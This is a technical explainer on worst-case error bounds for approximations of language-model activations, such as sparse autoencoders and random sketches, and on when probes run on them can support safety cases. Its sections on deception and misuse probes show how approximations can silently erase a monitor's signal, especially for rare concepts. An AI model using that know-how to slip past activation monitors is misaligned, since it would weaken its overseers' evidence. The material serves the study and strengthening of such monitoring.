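# Worst-case guarantees for approximations of neural network internals used in safety cases

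## Activations, linear readouts and safety cases

A neural network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, between its input and its output. Interpretability research tries to work out what these numbers encode. There are too many to read directly, so interpretability tools usually replace them with something simpler, such as a short code or a smaller vector. Researchers mostly judge the replacement by how closely it matches the original on average. A worst-case guarantee is stricter because it bounds the error for every measurement in a stated family. The difference matters most when a developer wants to cite one of those measurements as evidence that a system is safe.

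### Activations and linear readouts

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it has one vector per token, called the activation, x. The number of coordinates in x is the width, n, which is typically in the thousands. In a transformer, the design of almost all current language models, each layer adds its output to the vector it received, so later layers can still use what earlier layers contributed. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) gives the standard account of it.

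A linear readout is a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates, w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. It reduces thousands of numbers to one, which people then treat as a measurement of some concept. A linear probe is a readout whose weights were fitted to labelled examples. *Undercurrent* (2026) used 2,000 online comments, half of them toxic according to crowd ratings, and recorded one activation of the small model GPT-2 at the end of each comment. It fitted a probe to 70% of the comments. On the rest, the probe reached an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.85, which means that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 82 to 85% of the time.

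Probes are attractive as monitors because the network has already computed the activation, so they take very little extra compute to run. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, which informed the probes now running in public versions of Gemini. Their linear probe averages w·x over all the tokens of a prompt and flags the prompt if the average exceeds a threshold. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and the designs that coped better than the linear probe put a small neural network before the weighted sum. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) also reports better accuracy from a small recurrent model than from the usual linear readout. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*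 (2026) found that probes for harmful requests kept their accuracy on later versions of the same model, but flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful.

A linear readout can be a poor measurement even on the true activation, and no guarantee about an approximation can fix this. Linear readouts are still the natural place to start, because a probe containing a small neural network first takes weighted sums of x, as do many of the language model's own components. If an approximation gets those sums right, everything computed from them starts from nearly correct inputs.

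### The linear representation hypothesis

The usual explanation for the success of probes is the linear representation hypothesis: networks represent concepts as directions, and an activation is roughly a sum of them,

x ≈ b + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …,

where each v is a direction of length 1 for one concept, α is the strength of that concept in the text at hand, and b is a constant. If the directions are nearly perpendicular, then projecting x − b onto v₁ gives back roughly α₁.

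Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 447 new papers using the term in 2025, compared with two in 2022. They distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, on which every feature that a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, on which some are. The strong version is false, because some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and one kind of recurrent network encodes a token's position in concentric layers. The weak version has plenty of support, including linear readouts for sentiment, truthfulness and the latitude of places, but no counterexample could refute it because it claims only that some features are directions.

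A linear probe's accuracy also depends heavily on how the experimenter defines the concept. In a network trained on records of Othello games, linear probes distinguished black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy. When researchers instead trained probes to distinguish the current player's stones from the opponent's, accuracy in a middle layer rose to 99%.

Lee and colleagues therefore propose a testable definition. For a fixed network, layer, feature and dataset, the feature is linearly represented if some linear map predicts it with an average loss of at most ε. Because the loss is averaged, a feature can pass this test even if its readout fails badly on a rare input. Passing shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it.

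*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) explains the success of linear readouts by the transformer's architecture. The parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, and the final step that scores possible next tokens, act on the activation as linear maps. The paper proves that a feature read through such a part must lie in a fixed subspace. This theorem assumes that the feature is linearly decodable, so the paper's experiment is more informative. It shows that a network can use information that a linear readout doesn't find. A small transformer was trained to do division modulo 97, with a non-linear output stage instead of the usual linear one. The network reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. In some runs the network happened to arrange the numbers in a circle, and in those runs the probe worked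 too.

The guarantees discussed here concern the readout w that recovers a concept, which is a different object from the direction v along which the network writes it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, illustrate the difference with two overlapping concepts, "cat" and "happy". If the cat direction is (1, 0) and the happy direction is (0.6, 0.8), for example, the readout (1, −0.75) gives 1 on cat and 0 on happy, although it points along neither. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, add that directions and readouts respond differently to a change of units. Doubling the scale of the first coordinate doubles the first entry of every direction, but the first entry of every readout must halve to give the same answer.

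### Sparse autoencoders

If activations are sums of a few directions, a tool might recover those directions without anyone specifying them in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a trained model that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. The dictionary usually has many more entries than the activation has coordinates, on the theory that networks store more concepts than they have dimensions, which is possible because few concepts occur at once.

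The SAE's encoder computes a score for each dictionary vector, using a linear readout plus an offset, and sets every score below a threshold to zero. The remaining scores form the sparse code. The decoder multiplies each dictionary vector by its score, then adds the results and a constant to give the reconstruction x̂. The SAE is trained to minimize the squared length of x − x̂ plus a penalty on the number or size of the non-zero scores.

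Suppose an activation has two coordinates, x = (3.4, 3.7), and the dictionary contains the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder scores each vector by its dot product with x, with no offsets, and sets scores below 4 to zero. The scores are 3.4, 3.7 and 5.0, so the code is (0, 0, 5) and the reconstruction is x̂ = 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). The error x − x̂ is (0.4, −0.3). Its squared length is 0.25, about 1% of the squared length of x, which makes the approximation excellent by the usual measure. The readout w = (0.6, 0.8) gives 5 on both x and x̂. But the readout w = (0.8, −0.6) gives 0.5 on x and 0 on x̂, so the reconstruction loses all of that readout's signal.

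Real SAEs are far larger. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a set for the Qwen3 models. Those for the smallest model have dictionaries of about 16,000 or 65,000 vectors, with a target of 80 or 160 active at a time. They measured the fraction of the activations' variance that the reconstruction explains, and the damage to the model's next-token predictions when x̂ replaces x inside the running network. Doubling the number of active vectors barely changed the explained variance but generally reduced the damage to predictions, so the two scores do not measure the same thing.

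Replacing a model's activations with an SAE's reconstructions can make the model much worse. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 result in which GPT-4, with a 16-million-entry SAE inserted, predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. That figure is now old, but the paper also makes a more lasting point, that much of an error's size and direction can be predicted from the activation itself. This suggests that SAEs systematically miss some kinds of structure.

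Researchers also dispute whether the dictionary vectors are the network's real units. SAEs that differ only in their random starting point learn different features. But Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, found a stable core of features in two large embedding models (networks that turn a text into a single vector). About 70% of the features in SAEs with some 4,000 entries had a match in every larger SAE they trained, up to 131,072 entries. This is good evidence for common features but little evidence for rare ones, because under their theory small dictionaries recover the most common features first.

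### Low-rank versions, circuits and logs

Principal component analysis and the singular value decomposition are older ways to approximate activations than SAEs. They keep the directions along which activations vary most and discard the rest, which gives a low-rank version of the data. They cannot find more directions than the activation has coordinates, which is one reason Sharkey and colleagues no longer count them among the leading methods for decomposing language models.

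A circuit approximates a computation with a small set of connected components that is supposed to account for some behaviour. Everything outside the circuit is the error. Some researchers add "error nodes" for whatever their SAEs failed to reconstruct, so that the reconstruction and the error add up to the original activations, but the error nodes remain unexplained.

Compressed logs also matter when someone wants to check a model's activations later without storing them all. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents one for customers who want to confirm that a provider is running the model it advertises. The provider multiplies each activation, a vector of 4,096 or more numbers, by a random matrix and sends the customer the result, which has between 2 and 32 numbers in the main experiments. The customer repeats the computation on a trusted copy of the model and compares the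 results. Two output tokens were enough to detect, almost without error, that a provider had rounded the model's weights to four bits. This kind of short linear summary is called a sketch and is written Πx, where Π is the matrix and x is the activation. The sketch in *DiFR* is used to compare whole activations, which doesn't mean that someone could later run a toxicity probe on it.

### Safety cases and the error they inherit

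A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry, and note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind now both include them in their safety frameworks. Most of the evidence for AI systems so far comes from testing behaviour. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) points out that systems able to cause severe harm typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which no known method can establish through black-box tests alone. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) observes that tests also leave causes unclear, since finding a prompt that defeats a safeguard does not reveal which component failed. These limits have led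 to interest in evidence from inside the network. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) names interpretability as a possible input to safety cases, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists "mechanistic" evidence as a separate category.

Suppose, then, that a developer keeps compressed activations from a test, and that an auditor later applies a deception probe to them and finds nothing. The auditor has read x̂, but the network computed with x. For any readout,

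w·x = w·x̂ + w·(x − x̂),

and the auditor knows only the first term on the right. In the two-coordinate example, the second term held the entire signal. A safety case that cites the probe therefore needs a further premise, a bound on that second term for this particular w. A small average reconstruction error does not supply one. Circuits raise the same difficulty, since an argument from a circuit needs a premise about the components left out of it.

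Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* that current tools optimise for reconstruction accuracy or for human interpretability and cannot "make guarantees about what they miss". Their agenda borrows from the physics of systems with many scales and aims for guarantees that changes confined to the part an approximation discards cannot move a chosen observable by more than ε. They expect to get such guarantees first in toy models and under restricted conditions.

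Researchers can already work on a narrower problem, which is to prove a single error bound that holds for every linear readout w in a stated family. Numerical linear algebra has theorems of this kind for sketches. It is still unclear which families of readouts these theorems can cover, and how many numbers per activation that would require. No developer yet relies on such a bound for a frontier model.

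### Notation

Papers in this area use the same letters for different things; d, for example, is often the width. The symbols below keep one meaning throughout, as do x for an activation, x̂ for its reconstruction, w for a readout and Π for a sketching matrix.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | width: the number of coordinates in an activation |
| m | sketch dimension: how many numbers the sketch keeps per activation |
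| d | dimension of a subspace that a guarantee covers |
| N | number of readouts in a finite list |
| T | number of activations |
| k | number of features active at once in an activation |
| ε | the error that a guarantee allows |

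## Average error and worst-case error

A claim that an approximation's error is "at most ε" is incomplete unless it specifies which errors it covers. For linear readouts, the error can vary with the readout, the input to the network and, if the approximation uses randomness, the random draw. For each of these separately, a bound can hold on average or in every case.

| What varies | Average | Every |
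|---|---|---|
| Readout w | Mean squared error of a readout that points in a random direction | Largest error of any readout in the stated family |
| Input | Mean over a dataset or a distribution of text | Largest error on any input the network could receive |
| Random draw of Π | Mean over all the matrices that the procedure could produce | A bound that holds whichever matrix comes out |

Reconstruction error is usually an average over inputs. Theorists who study what neural networks can compute often use a stricter standard, the worst-case error. For example, *Neural Networks With Dense Computational Graphs Are Not Universal Approximators* (Rauchwerger, Jegelka and Levie, 2026) defines the distance between a function and its approximation as the largest gap between them anywhere in the input domain.

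### Random draws

An average over draws can be correct while nearly every draw is badly wrong. For example, if a sketch Π has one row of independent standard normal entries, the square of Πx equals the squared length of x on average. But a variance formula in *Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra* (2020), a survey of the field, implies that the standard deviation of this estimate is √2 times the squared length, so one draw is almost useless. Averaging the squares over m rows reduces the standard deviation to √(2/m) times the squared length, which is 10% at m = 200.

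A bound usually can't hold for every draw, because a random matrix can always come out badly by chance. Theorems therefore allow a small probability of failure, and it matters whether that probability applies to each readout separately or to all of them together. *On Sketching Quadratic Forms* (2015) defines both versions. Under a "for each" guarantee, the readout is fixed before the sketch is drawn, and the sketch has, for example, a 90% chance of working for that readout. Under a "for all" guarantee, the sketch has a 90% chance of working for every readout at once. With 1,000 readouts, the "for each" guarantee allows 100 wrong answers in every draw.

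A uniform, or "for all", guarantee can require much more storage than a "for each" guarantee. Suppose someone wants to compress the covariance matrix of the activations, an n × n table from which one can compute the variance of any readout, and to recover each variance to within a factor of 1 ± ε. *On Sketching Quadratic Forms* proves that for a general matrix of this type, the "for each" version needs a number of bits roughly proportional to n/ε², whereas the "for all" version needs on the order of n² bits, about as many as storing the whole table.

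### The error on one activation

The error on a single activation x is e = x − x̂, where x̂ is the approximation of x. A frozen readout keeps its weights w from the original activations, so replacing x with x̂ changes its value by |w·e|. Doubling the weights doubles this change, so it makes sense to compare readouts whose weight vectors have length 1.

For a unit readout w, w·e is the length of e multiplied by the cosine of the angle between w and e. The largest possible error is therefore the length of e, and it occurs when w points along e. In the two-coordinate example above, e was (0.4, −0.3), which has length 0.5. The readout (0.8, −0.6), which lost its entire signal, points in the same direction as e.

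A readout along a random unit vector w typically has a much smaller error than the worst readout, which points along the error vector e. The squares of w's n coordinates sum to 1, so by symmetry each square averages 1/n, and the mean of (w·e)² is the squared length of e divided by n. The worst readout's error is the full length of e, which is √n times the root-mean-square error of a random readout, or 64 times at a width of 4,096.

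### Averaging over inputs

The direction of e changes from one activation to the next, so a readout that does badly on one input may do well on most others. To describe a whole dataset, define the n × n matrix

M = E[eeᵀ],

where E denotes the average over inputs. The entry in row i and column j is the average of eᵢeⱼ, and the mean squared error of a readout w is wᵀMw. The sum of the diagonal entries, called the trace and written tr M, is the average squared length of e. This is the reconstruction error before anyone divides it by the total variance.

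Like any matrix of this form, M has n perpendicular eigenvectors. The eigenvalues μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … ≥ μₙ ≥ 0 are the mean squared errors of readouts along those directions, and they add up to tr M. Any other unit readout has an error equal to a weighted average of the eigenvalues, with weights given by its squared components along the eigenvectors. Two results follow:

- The worst unit readout has mean squared error μ₁.
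- A random unit readout has mean squared error tr M / n, on average.

The ratio of worst-case to average error is n divided by tr M / μ₁. *Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra* calls tr M / μ₁ the intrinsic dimension of the matrix and interprets it as the number of "energetic" directions. If the error spreads evenly over all n directions, the intrinsic dimension is n and the worst readout does no worse than a random one. If a reconstruction error of the same size always lies along one direction, the intrinsic dimension is 1 and the worst readout's error is n times the average.

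Anyone who has the original activations can compute μ₁ directly. At a width of 4,096, M has about 17 million entries, which is small by current standards, so this takes little compute. Reporting μ₁ next to the reconstruction error would give the worst case over readouts as well as the average, but μ₁ would still be an average over the inputs in the dataset.

### What reconstruction error already guarantees

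Total reconstruction error provides a worst-case guarantee. The eigenvalues of M are non-negative and add up to tr M, so the largest cannot exceed tr M. Every unit readout, including any that nobody has thought of yet, therefore has a mean squared error no greater than the total reconstruction error. Researchers already report this total, so the guarantee requires no further measurement. *Lecture Notes on Randomized Linear Algebra* (2016) uses the same inequality, stated in terms of matrix norms, to turn a bound on total error into a bound on the error in the worst direction.

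The guarantee is usually too weak to be useful. If a readout's variance is smaller than tr M, the bound allows an error as large as that variance, and replacing the readout with a constant could achieve the same error.

Suppose that activations have width 4,096 and that we measure variance and error as shares of the activations' total variance, after subtracting the mean. An approximation that explains 99% of the variance then has tr M = 0.01. A unit readout that carries 0.2% of the variance has about eight times the variance of the average direction. If the approximation replaces the component of x along this readout with its mean, the error there is 0.002, which leaves 0.008 for other directions. The readout then returns the same number for every input, even though the approximation still explains 99% of the variance.

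A random readout in this example has a mean squared error of 0.01/4,096, or about 0.0000024, and the erased readout's error is about 820 times as large. The same error budget is enough to erase five perpendicular readouts of this size.

The bound is useful for readouts with a lot of variance. A readout with 5% of the total variance can have an error of at most a fifth of its own variance. But variances along perpendicular directions add up to the total, so at most 100 of any 4,096 perpendicular readouts can have 1% or more. For the other 3,996 or more, the bound allows an error larger than the readout's own variance.

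Numerical analysts have long known that total error can be misleading. *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) warns that bounds on total error (the "Frobenius norm") are "typically vacuous" for noisy data. Its example is a square matrix made of a simple signal plus random noise. If the matrix has 4,096 rows, the signal has a weight of 1 and the noise has a weight of 1/4, an approximation that keeps only the signal has a total error of about 16. One that keeps only the noise is useless, but its total error is just 1. The largest error in any single direction ranks them the other way, at about 0.5 for the approximation that keeps the signal and at least about 1 for the one that keeps the noise.

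### Absolute and relative error

The erased readout's absolute error looked small at 0.002, but its relative error was 100% because the error equalled the readout's variance. Relative error is usually more meaningful because a monitor has to separate high scores from low ones, and how much an error matters depends on its size relative to the gap between them.

Absolute error also depends on the scale of the weights. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, study the readout, the last step of a network, which turns an activation into scores for the possible outputs. If the readout multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1, an error in the first direction adds 10,000 times as much to the squared error of the scores as an equal error in the second. Relative error doesn't change when someone rescales a readout, or changes the units of the activations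 and adjusts the weights to match.

No approximation confined to fewer than n dimensions can have a small relative error for every readout. Some direction is perpendicular to the subspace containing the approximation, so a readout along that direction returns a constant. If the original activations vary in that direction, the relative error is 100%. A guarantee on relative error therefore has to be limited to a restricted family of readouts.

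The usual score is itself a ratio, but it divides by the total variance rather than by the variance of any particular readout. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show how misleading this can be when one direction dominates. Let p be that direction's share of the variance. The unexplained fraction then splits into two parts:

unexplained overall = p × (unexplained along it) + (1 − p) × (unexplained elsewhere).

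If the dominant direction holds a fraction p of the total variance and an SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, the unexplained fraction of the variance outside that direction is about 1/(1 − p) times the reported one. SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. The ratio also depends on the units. For an OpenAI SAE trained on GPT-2, the unexplained fraction outside the dominant direction was 10.9 times the overall figure in the original units, but only 1.03 times after normalising each activation.

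### Rare inputs

Even μ₁ is an average over inputs, so it can miss rare failures. Suppose an approximation normally has a squared error of 1% of the total variance, but fails completely on one input in a million, with a squared error of 100%. Its average error rises from 1% to only 1.0001%, yet a service that handles 100 million inputs a day would have about 100 of these failures daily. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, similarly argue that low-probability harmful outputs eventually become certainties with large-scale use.

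The average error limits how common large errors can be. By Markov's inequality, the share of inputs whose squared error is at least t is at most tr M / t. With an average error of 1%, complete failure can affect at most one input in a hundred. This bound is far higher than the one-in-a-billion failure rates expected of systems that could cause severe harm.

Testing more inputs helps only up to a point, because a random test of 100,000 inputs would still miss a one-in-a-million failure about 90% of the time. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for better methods, using small transformers and outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Searching for inputs likely to trigger the output and extrapolating from typical activations both gave better estimates than random sampling. But Parulekar and Liu note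 that for the rarest outputs the search often finds no trigger and returns an estimate of zero, which would be dangerous in a safety argument. These methods also estimate a probability without bounding it, and adversaries can make rare inputs common by seeking them out.

An approximation can have a low average error and still erase the readout of a rare concept. Suppose that a concept appears in one activation in 10,000, and that its contribution is then as large as a typical whole activation. It still accounts for only about 0.01% of the variance, far below a reconstruction error of 1%, so training may do little to make an SAE represent it. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that an SAE failed to learn a feature for purple underparts, which very few birds had in a collection of photographs, and attributes the failure to the lack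 of training signal. The behaviours that a safety monitor looks for may also be rare in ordinary data, which would leave their readouts among the least protected.

### Frozen and refitted readouts

So far, the readout has been frozen, meaning that it keeps its original weights. A refitted readout is instead trained afresh on the approximation, using labelled examples. If x̂ = −x, the reconstruction error is 400% of the variance and every frozen readout has the wrong sign, but a refitted readout can recover the original outputs by flipping the sign of its weights. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proves a general version of this result for ridge regression, a standard fitting method that penalises large weights. When the activations and their approximations have the same width, readouts fitted to each make identical predictions for every possible labelling if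 and only if the approximations are a rotation or reflection of the activations.

Success with a frozen readout mostly implies success with a refitted one, rather than the reverse. If a frozen readout still works on x̂, a least-squares refit does at least as well on the data used to fit it, because the old weights remain an option. Refitting can also recover some erased readouts if what remains in x̂ is correlated with what was lost. Without such correlation, no linear refit will recover the signal.

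A probe already in use is a frozen readout, and so are the weighted sums that the network's later layers compute, so a guarantee about refitted readouts does not show that an existing probe will keep working. An auditor also needs labelled examples to refit a readout.

Average and worst cases also differ for refitted readouts, where the family consists of labellings, each assigning one target value to every input. In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) fit the best readout for a labelling to each of two sets of activations and measure how well the predictions agree. The worst agreement over all labellings of a fixed size is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix, and the average is a trace. They show that several popular measures of similarity between networks are such averages, so two networks can score high but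 agree poorly on some labellings. Deshpande similarly found that SAEs trained to preserve refitted readouts improved on ordinary SAEs for most labellings but not all.

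## Guarantees for a finite list of readouts

A finite list is the simplest family of readouts to protect. Suppose a developer lists N frozen readouts, then compresses T activations and wants every readout to stay accurate on every activation. Multiplying each activation by the same random matrix achieves this, and the number of rows the matrix needs grows only with the logarithm of N × T. This follows from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984.

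### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that, for any K points and any ε between 0 and 1/2, some linear map into m dimensions multiplies every squared distance between two points by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where m is at most a constant times ln K / ε². This bound on m does not depend on the original number of dimensions.

Kakade and Shakhnarovich (2009), in *Random Projections*, give a short proof in two steps. The first step concerns a single fixed vector x, with length ‖x‖. Fill Π with independent normal entries of mean 0 and variance 1/m. Each coordinate of Πx is then normal with variance ‖x‖²/m, so the squared length of Πx equals ‖x‖² times the average of m squared standard normals. This average is usually close to 1. Applying Markov's inequality to the exponential of the sum shows how rarely it strays:

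P(|‖Πx‖² − ‖x‖²| > ε‖x‖²) ≤ 2 exp(−(ε² − ε³)m/4).

The second step is a union bound. The chance that at least one of several failures happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. K points have fewer than K²/2 pairwise differences, so the chance that Π distorts any of them too much is below K² exp(−(ε² − ε³)m/4). Once m reaches 8 ln K / (ε² − ε³), that chance is below 1, so a suitable matrix exists. Because the failure probability falls exponentially with m, squaring the number of points only doubles the number of rows needed.

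### From distances to readouts

A readout is an inner product, and inner products follow from lengths by the polarisation identity,

4 w·x = ‖w + x‖² − ‖w − x‖².

Take w and x of length 1, and suppose that Π preserves the squared lengths of w + x and w − x to within a factor of 1 ± ε. Then 4(Πw·Πx) differs from 4 w·x by at most ε(‖w + x‖² + ‖w − x‖²), which equals 4ε. Dividing by 4 and allowing for other lengths gives

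|Πw·Πx − w·x| ≤ ε‖w‖‖x‖.

Each pair of a readout and an activation involves two vectors, so it fails with probability at most 4 exp(−(ε² − ε³)m/4). Adding up over all NT pairs, the bound holds for the whole list with probability at least 1 − δ once

m ≥ 4 ln(4NT/δ) / (ε² − ε³).

To use this, an auditor stores Πx for each activation, computes Πw for each readout and takes dot products. These equal the outputs of the frozen readout w on the reconstruction x̂ = ΠᵀΠx. The guarantee requires that the readouts and activations do not depend on the draw of Π, so it doesn't cover a readout that someone chooses after seeing the sketch. Extending it to an infinite family, such as every readout in a subspace, requires a further argument.

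### What the guarantee costs

The table gives the number of rows for a failure probability of δ = 0.01.

| Allowed error ε | 1 readout, 1 activation | 10,000 readouts, 1 million activations | 1 million readouts, 1 billion activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 190 | 930 | 1,300 |
| 0.3 | 380 | 1,840 | 2,570 |
| 0.2 | 750 | 3,630 | 5,070 |
| 0.1 | 2,660 | 12,900 | 18,000 |
| 0.05 | 10,100 | 48,900 | 68,300 |
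| 0.02 | 61,100 | 296,000 | 414,000 |

Going from one pair to ten billion pairs makes the sketch only about five times as long. Its length m depends much more strongly on accuracy, and halving ε roughly quadruples it. For a model of width 4,096, the middle column shows that at ε = 0.3 the sketch is less than half as long as the activation, but at ε = 0.1 it is three times as long. In that case it would be better to keep the activation itself, which has no error.

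Tadić, Becker and Neville (2024), in *Node Similarities under Random Projections*, analyse the inner product directly instead of through lengths, which lowers the bound from 12,900 rows to about 12,500. If w and x are almost perpendicular, a direct calculation needs only about 5,700 rows, which still exceeds 4,096. A different kind of random matrix would not greatly reduce the number of rows needed to preserve lengths. Burr, Gao and Knoll (2018), in *Optimal Bounds for Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transformations*, prove that for one vector the smallest possible m approaches 4 ln(1/δ)/ε² as ε and δ shrink.

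Anyone who still has the original activations can also remove δ by drawing Π, computing the error for all ten billion pairs, and drawing again if any error is too large. This takes little compute by current standards, and the largest measured error may be well below ε‖w‖‖x‖.

### Readouts with small values

The bound scales with ‖w‖‖x‖ rather than with the value w·x because the noise in a sketch depends on the lengths of the vectors. Each row of Π contributes the product of two random numbers. The products average out to the right answer, but they vary widely even when that answer is zero. Tadić and colleagues' analysis gives the variance of the sketched value as

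(‖w‖²‖x‖² + (w·x)²) / m.

For nearly perpendicular vectors, the typical error is therefore about ‖w‖‖x‖/√m, however small w·x is.

Since w·x equals ‖w‖‖x‖ times the cosine of the angle between the vectors, ε should be compared with that cosine. A readout that accounts for 0.2% of an activation's squared length, the same share as the erased readout in the earlier example, has a cosine of √0.002, or about 0.045. A bound with ε = 0.1 therefore allows an error more than twice the readout's value. Keeping the error below half the value requires ε near 0.02 and about 296,000 rows, 72 times the width of a 4,096-dimensional model.

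Such small cosines are normal. As with shares of variance, at most 100 of 4,096 perpendicular readouts can have a cosine of 0.1 or more with a given activation. Tadić and colleagues give a more extreme example from network data, in which one vector lists the connections of a node with very many and the other those of a node with few. With ε = 0.01, the bound permits an error 100 times the true value. They recommend dividing by the sketched lengths to compare cosines, which reduces the noise for vectors that point in similar directions but hardly at all for nearly perpendicular ones.

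Typical errors are much smaller than the guaranteed maximum. With 1,840 rows, the bound is 0.3, while the typical error is 0.023, about half the value of the readout with cosine 0.045. Averaging over many activations doesn't reliably reduce this error, because they all use the same Π and similar activations get similar errors. The logs in *DiFR*'s main experiments had at most 32 numbers, so a probe run on them would typically be off by about 0.18‖w‖‖x‖, four times the value of that readout.

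Measuring signals by their cosine discards the activation's length, but this seems to lose little information about concepts. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compared probes on raw activations with probes on activations rescaled to length 1 and found almost no difference in accuracy across Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Probes that used only the length did little better than chance.

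A large component that most readouts ignore, such as one of Delisle and Tan's dominant directions, can still increase the error. If one direction holds 99% of an activation's squared length, storing that component exactly and sketching only the rest reduces the length that the error depends on by a factor of ten. The sketch dimension m can then be about 100 times smaller for the same absolute error.

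The reconstruction x̂ = ΠᵀΠx would fail the usual test for an approximation, which is low total squared error. Adding the variance above over all n coordinates gives an expected squared error of (n + 1)/m times ‖x‖², or about 220% at a width of 4,096 and m = 1,840. Replacing every activation with zero would give a lower error, 100%, but would erase every readout. The sketch's large total error has little effect on any one readout on the list because it is spread over thousands of directions.

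### Lower bounds

*Lower Bounds for Oblivious Subspace Embeddings* (Nelson and Nguyễn, 2013) shows that the union bound overestimates the number of rows needed by at most a constant factor, even though it treats the failures as if they never overlapped. Any procedure that draws a random matrix without knowledge of the data, and preserves the lengths of any K vectors with probability 1 − δ, needs at least a constant times ln(K/δ)/ε² rows, or a constant times n if that is smaller.

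Larsen and Nelson (2016), in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma*, prove that for most values of ε, some sets of K points cannot be compressed below a constant times ln(ε²K)/ε² dimensions while preserving distances, even by a nonlinear map fitted to the data. The sets in their proof resemble readouts and activations. Each readout picks out one coordinate, and each activation has k equal non-zero coordinates, with k chosen so that each equals 16ε. The inner product of a readout and an activation is therefore 16ε if the activation is non-zero at that coordinate and 0 otherwise. A map that preserves distances changes these inner products by at most 4ε, so the non-zero coordinates can still be identified from the compressed vectors. There are so many ways to choose those coordinates that vectors with too few dimensions could not distinguish them all.

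Changing the storage format does not avoid this limit either. Alon and Klartag (2016), in *Optimal compression of approximate inner products and dimension reduction*, bound the number of bits needed by any data structure that returns inner products to within ε. In the worst case, K vectors of length at most 1 need on the order of ln K / ε² bits each, provided that their width is at least ln K / ε². For a million vectors of width 4,096, this condition holds at ε = 0.1 but not at ε = 0.02. At ε = 0.02, their results imply that the width can be reduced by at most a constant factor in the worst case, so most of the compression has to come from storing each coordinate with fewer bits.

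Larsen and Nelson conjectured a formula for the smallest possible dimension, up to a constant factor, and Jain (2026) proved it in *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma*. For K points of width n, the formula is the minimum of n, K − 1 and ln(2 + ε²K)/ε². With a million points and ε = 0.1, ln(2 + ε²K) is about a third smaller than ln K.

Jain's map is linear but fitted to the points. The construction, which GPT-5.6 Sol produced in response to Jain's prompts, starts from the identity matrix and changes it in small random steps until its rank has halved, then repeats. When the squared length of one of the vectors reaches its limit, later steps must leave that length unchanged. A symmetric matrix with r rows has about r²/2 free entries, and each such constraint removes one degree of freedom, so the process can continue with many vectors at their limits, whereas the union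 bound allows no failures. However, the guarantee covers only the points used to build the map, so it does not extend to readouts added later.

All of these lower bounds are for the hardest possible sets of vectors, and real activations may be easier to compress. *Representational Capacity* (2026) gives an example from the related problem of how many nearly perpendicular vectors fit in a given width. For Llama 2 7B, with width 4,096 and ε = 0.0645, the lemma guarantees room for only about eight such vectors, yet the model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The paper attributes the gap to training, which finds much better arrangements than random ones. Sketching is more constrained, because a sketch has to preserve the vectors it is given, while training can adjust a network's vectors.

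### Classifying from random projections

Experiments with far smaller sketches have given good results. Kalyoncuoglu and Miftachov (2025), in *High-Dimensional Search, Low-Dimensional Solution*, fine-tuned three networks, froze them, multiplied their final-layer activations by a random normal matrix, and trained a new linear classifier on the result.

| Network and task | Width | Accuracy at full width | Sketch dimension m | Accuracy from the sketch |
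|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 100 kinds of image | 2,048 | 82.40% | 128 | 80.19% |
| ViT-B/16, 100 kinds of image | 768 | 94.02% | 64 | 93.28% |
| BERT-base, relations between sentences | 768 | 83.74% | 64 | 83.64% |

Principal component analysis did only slightly better. With 128 dimensions it reached 81.21% on the ResNet task.

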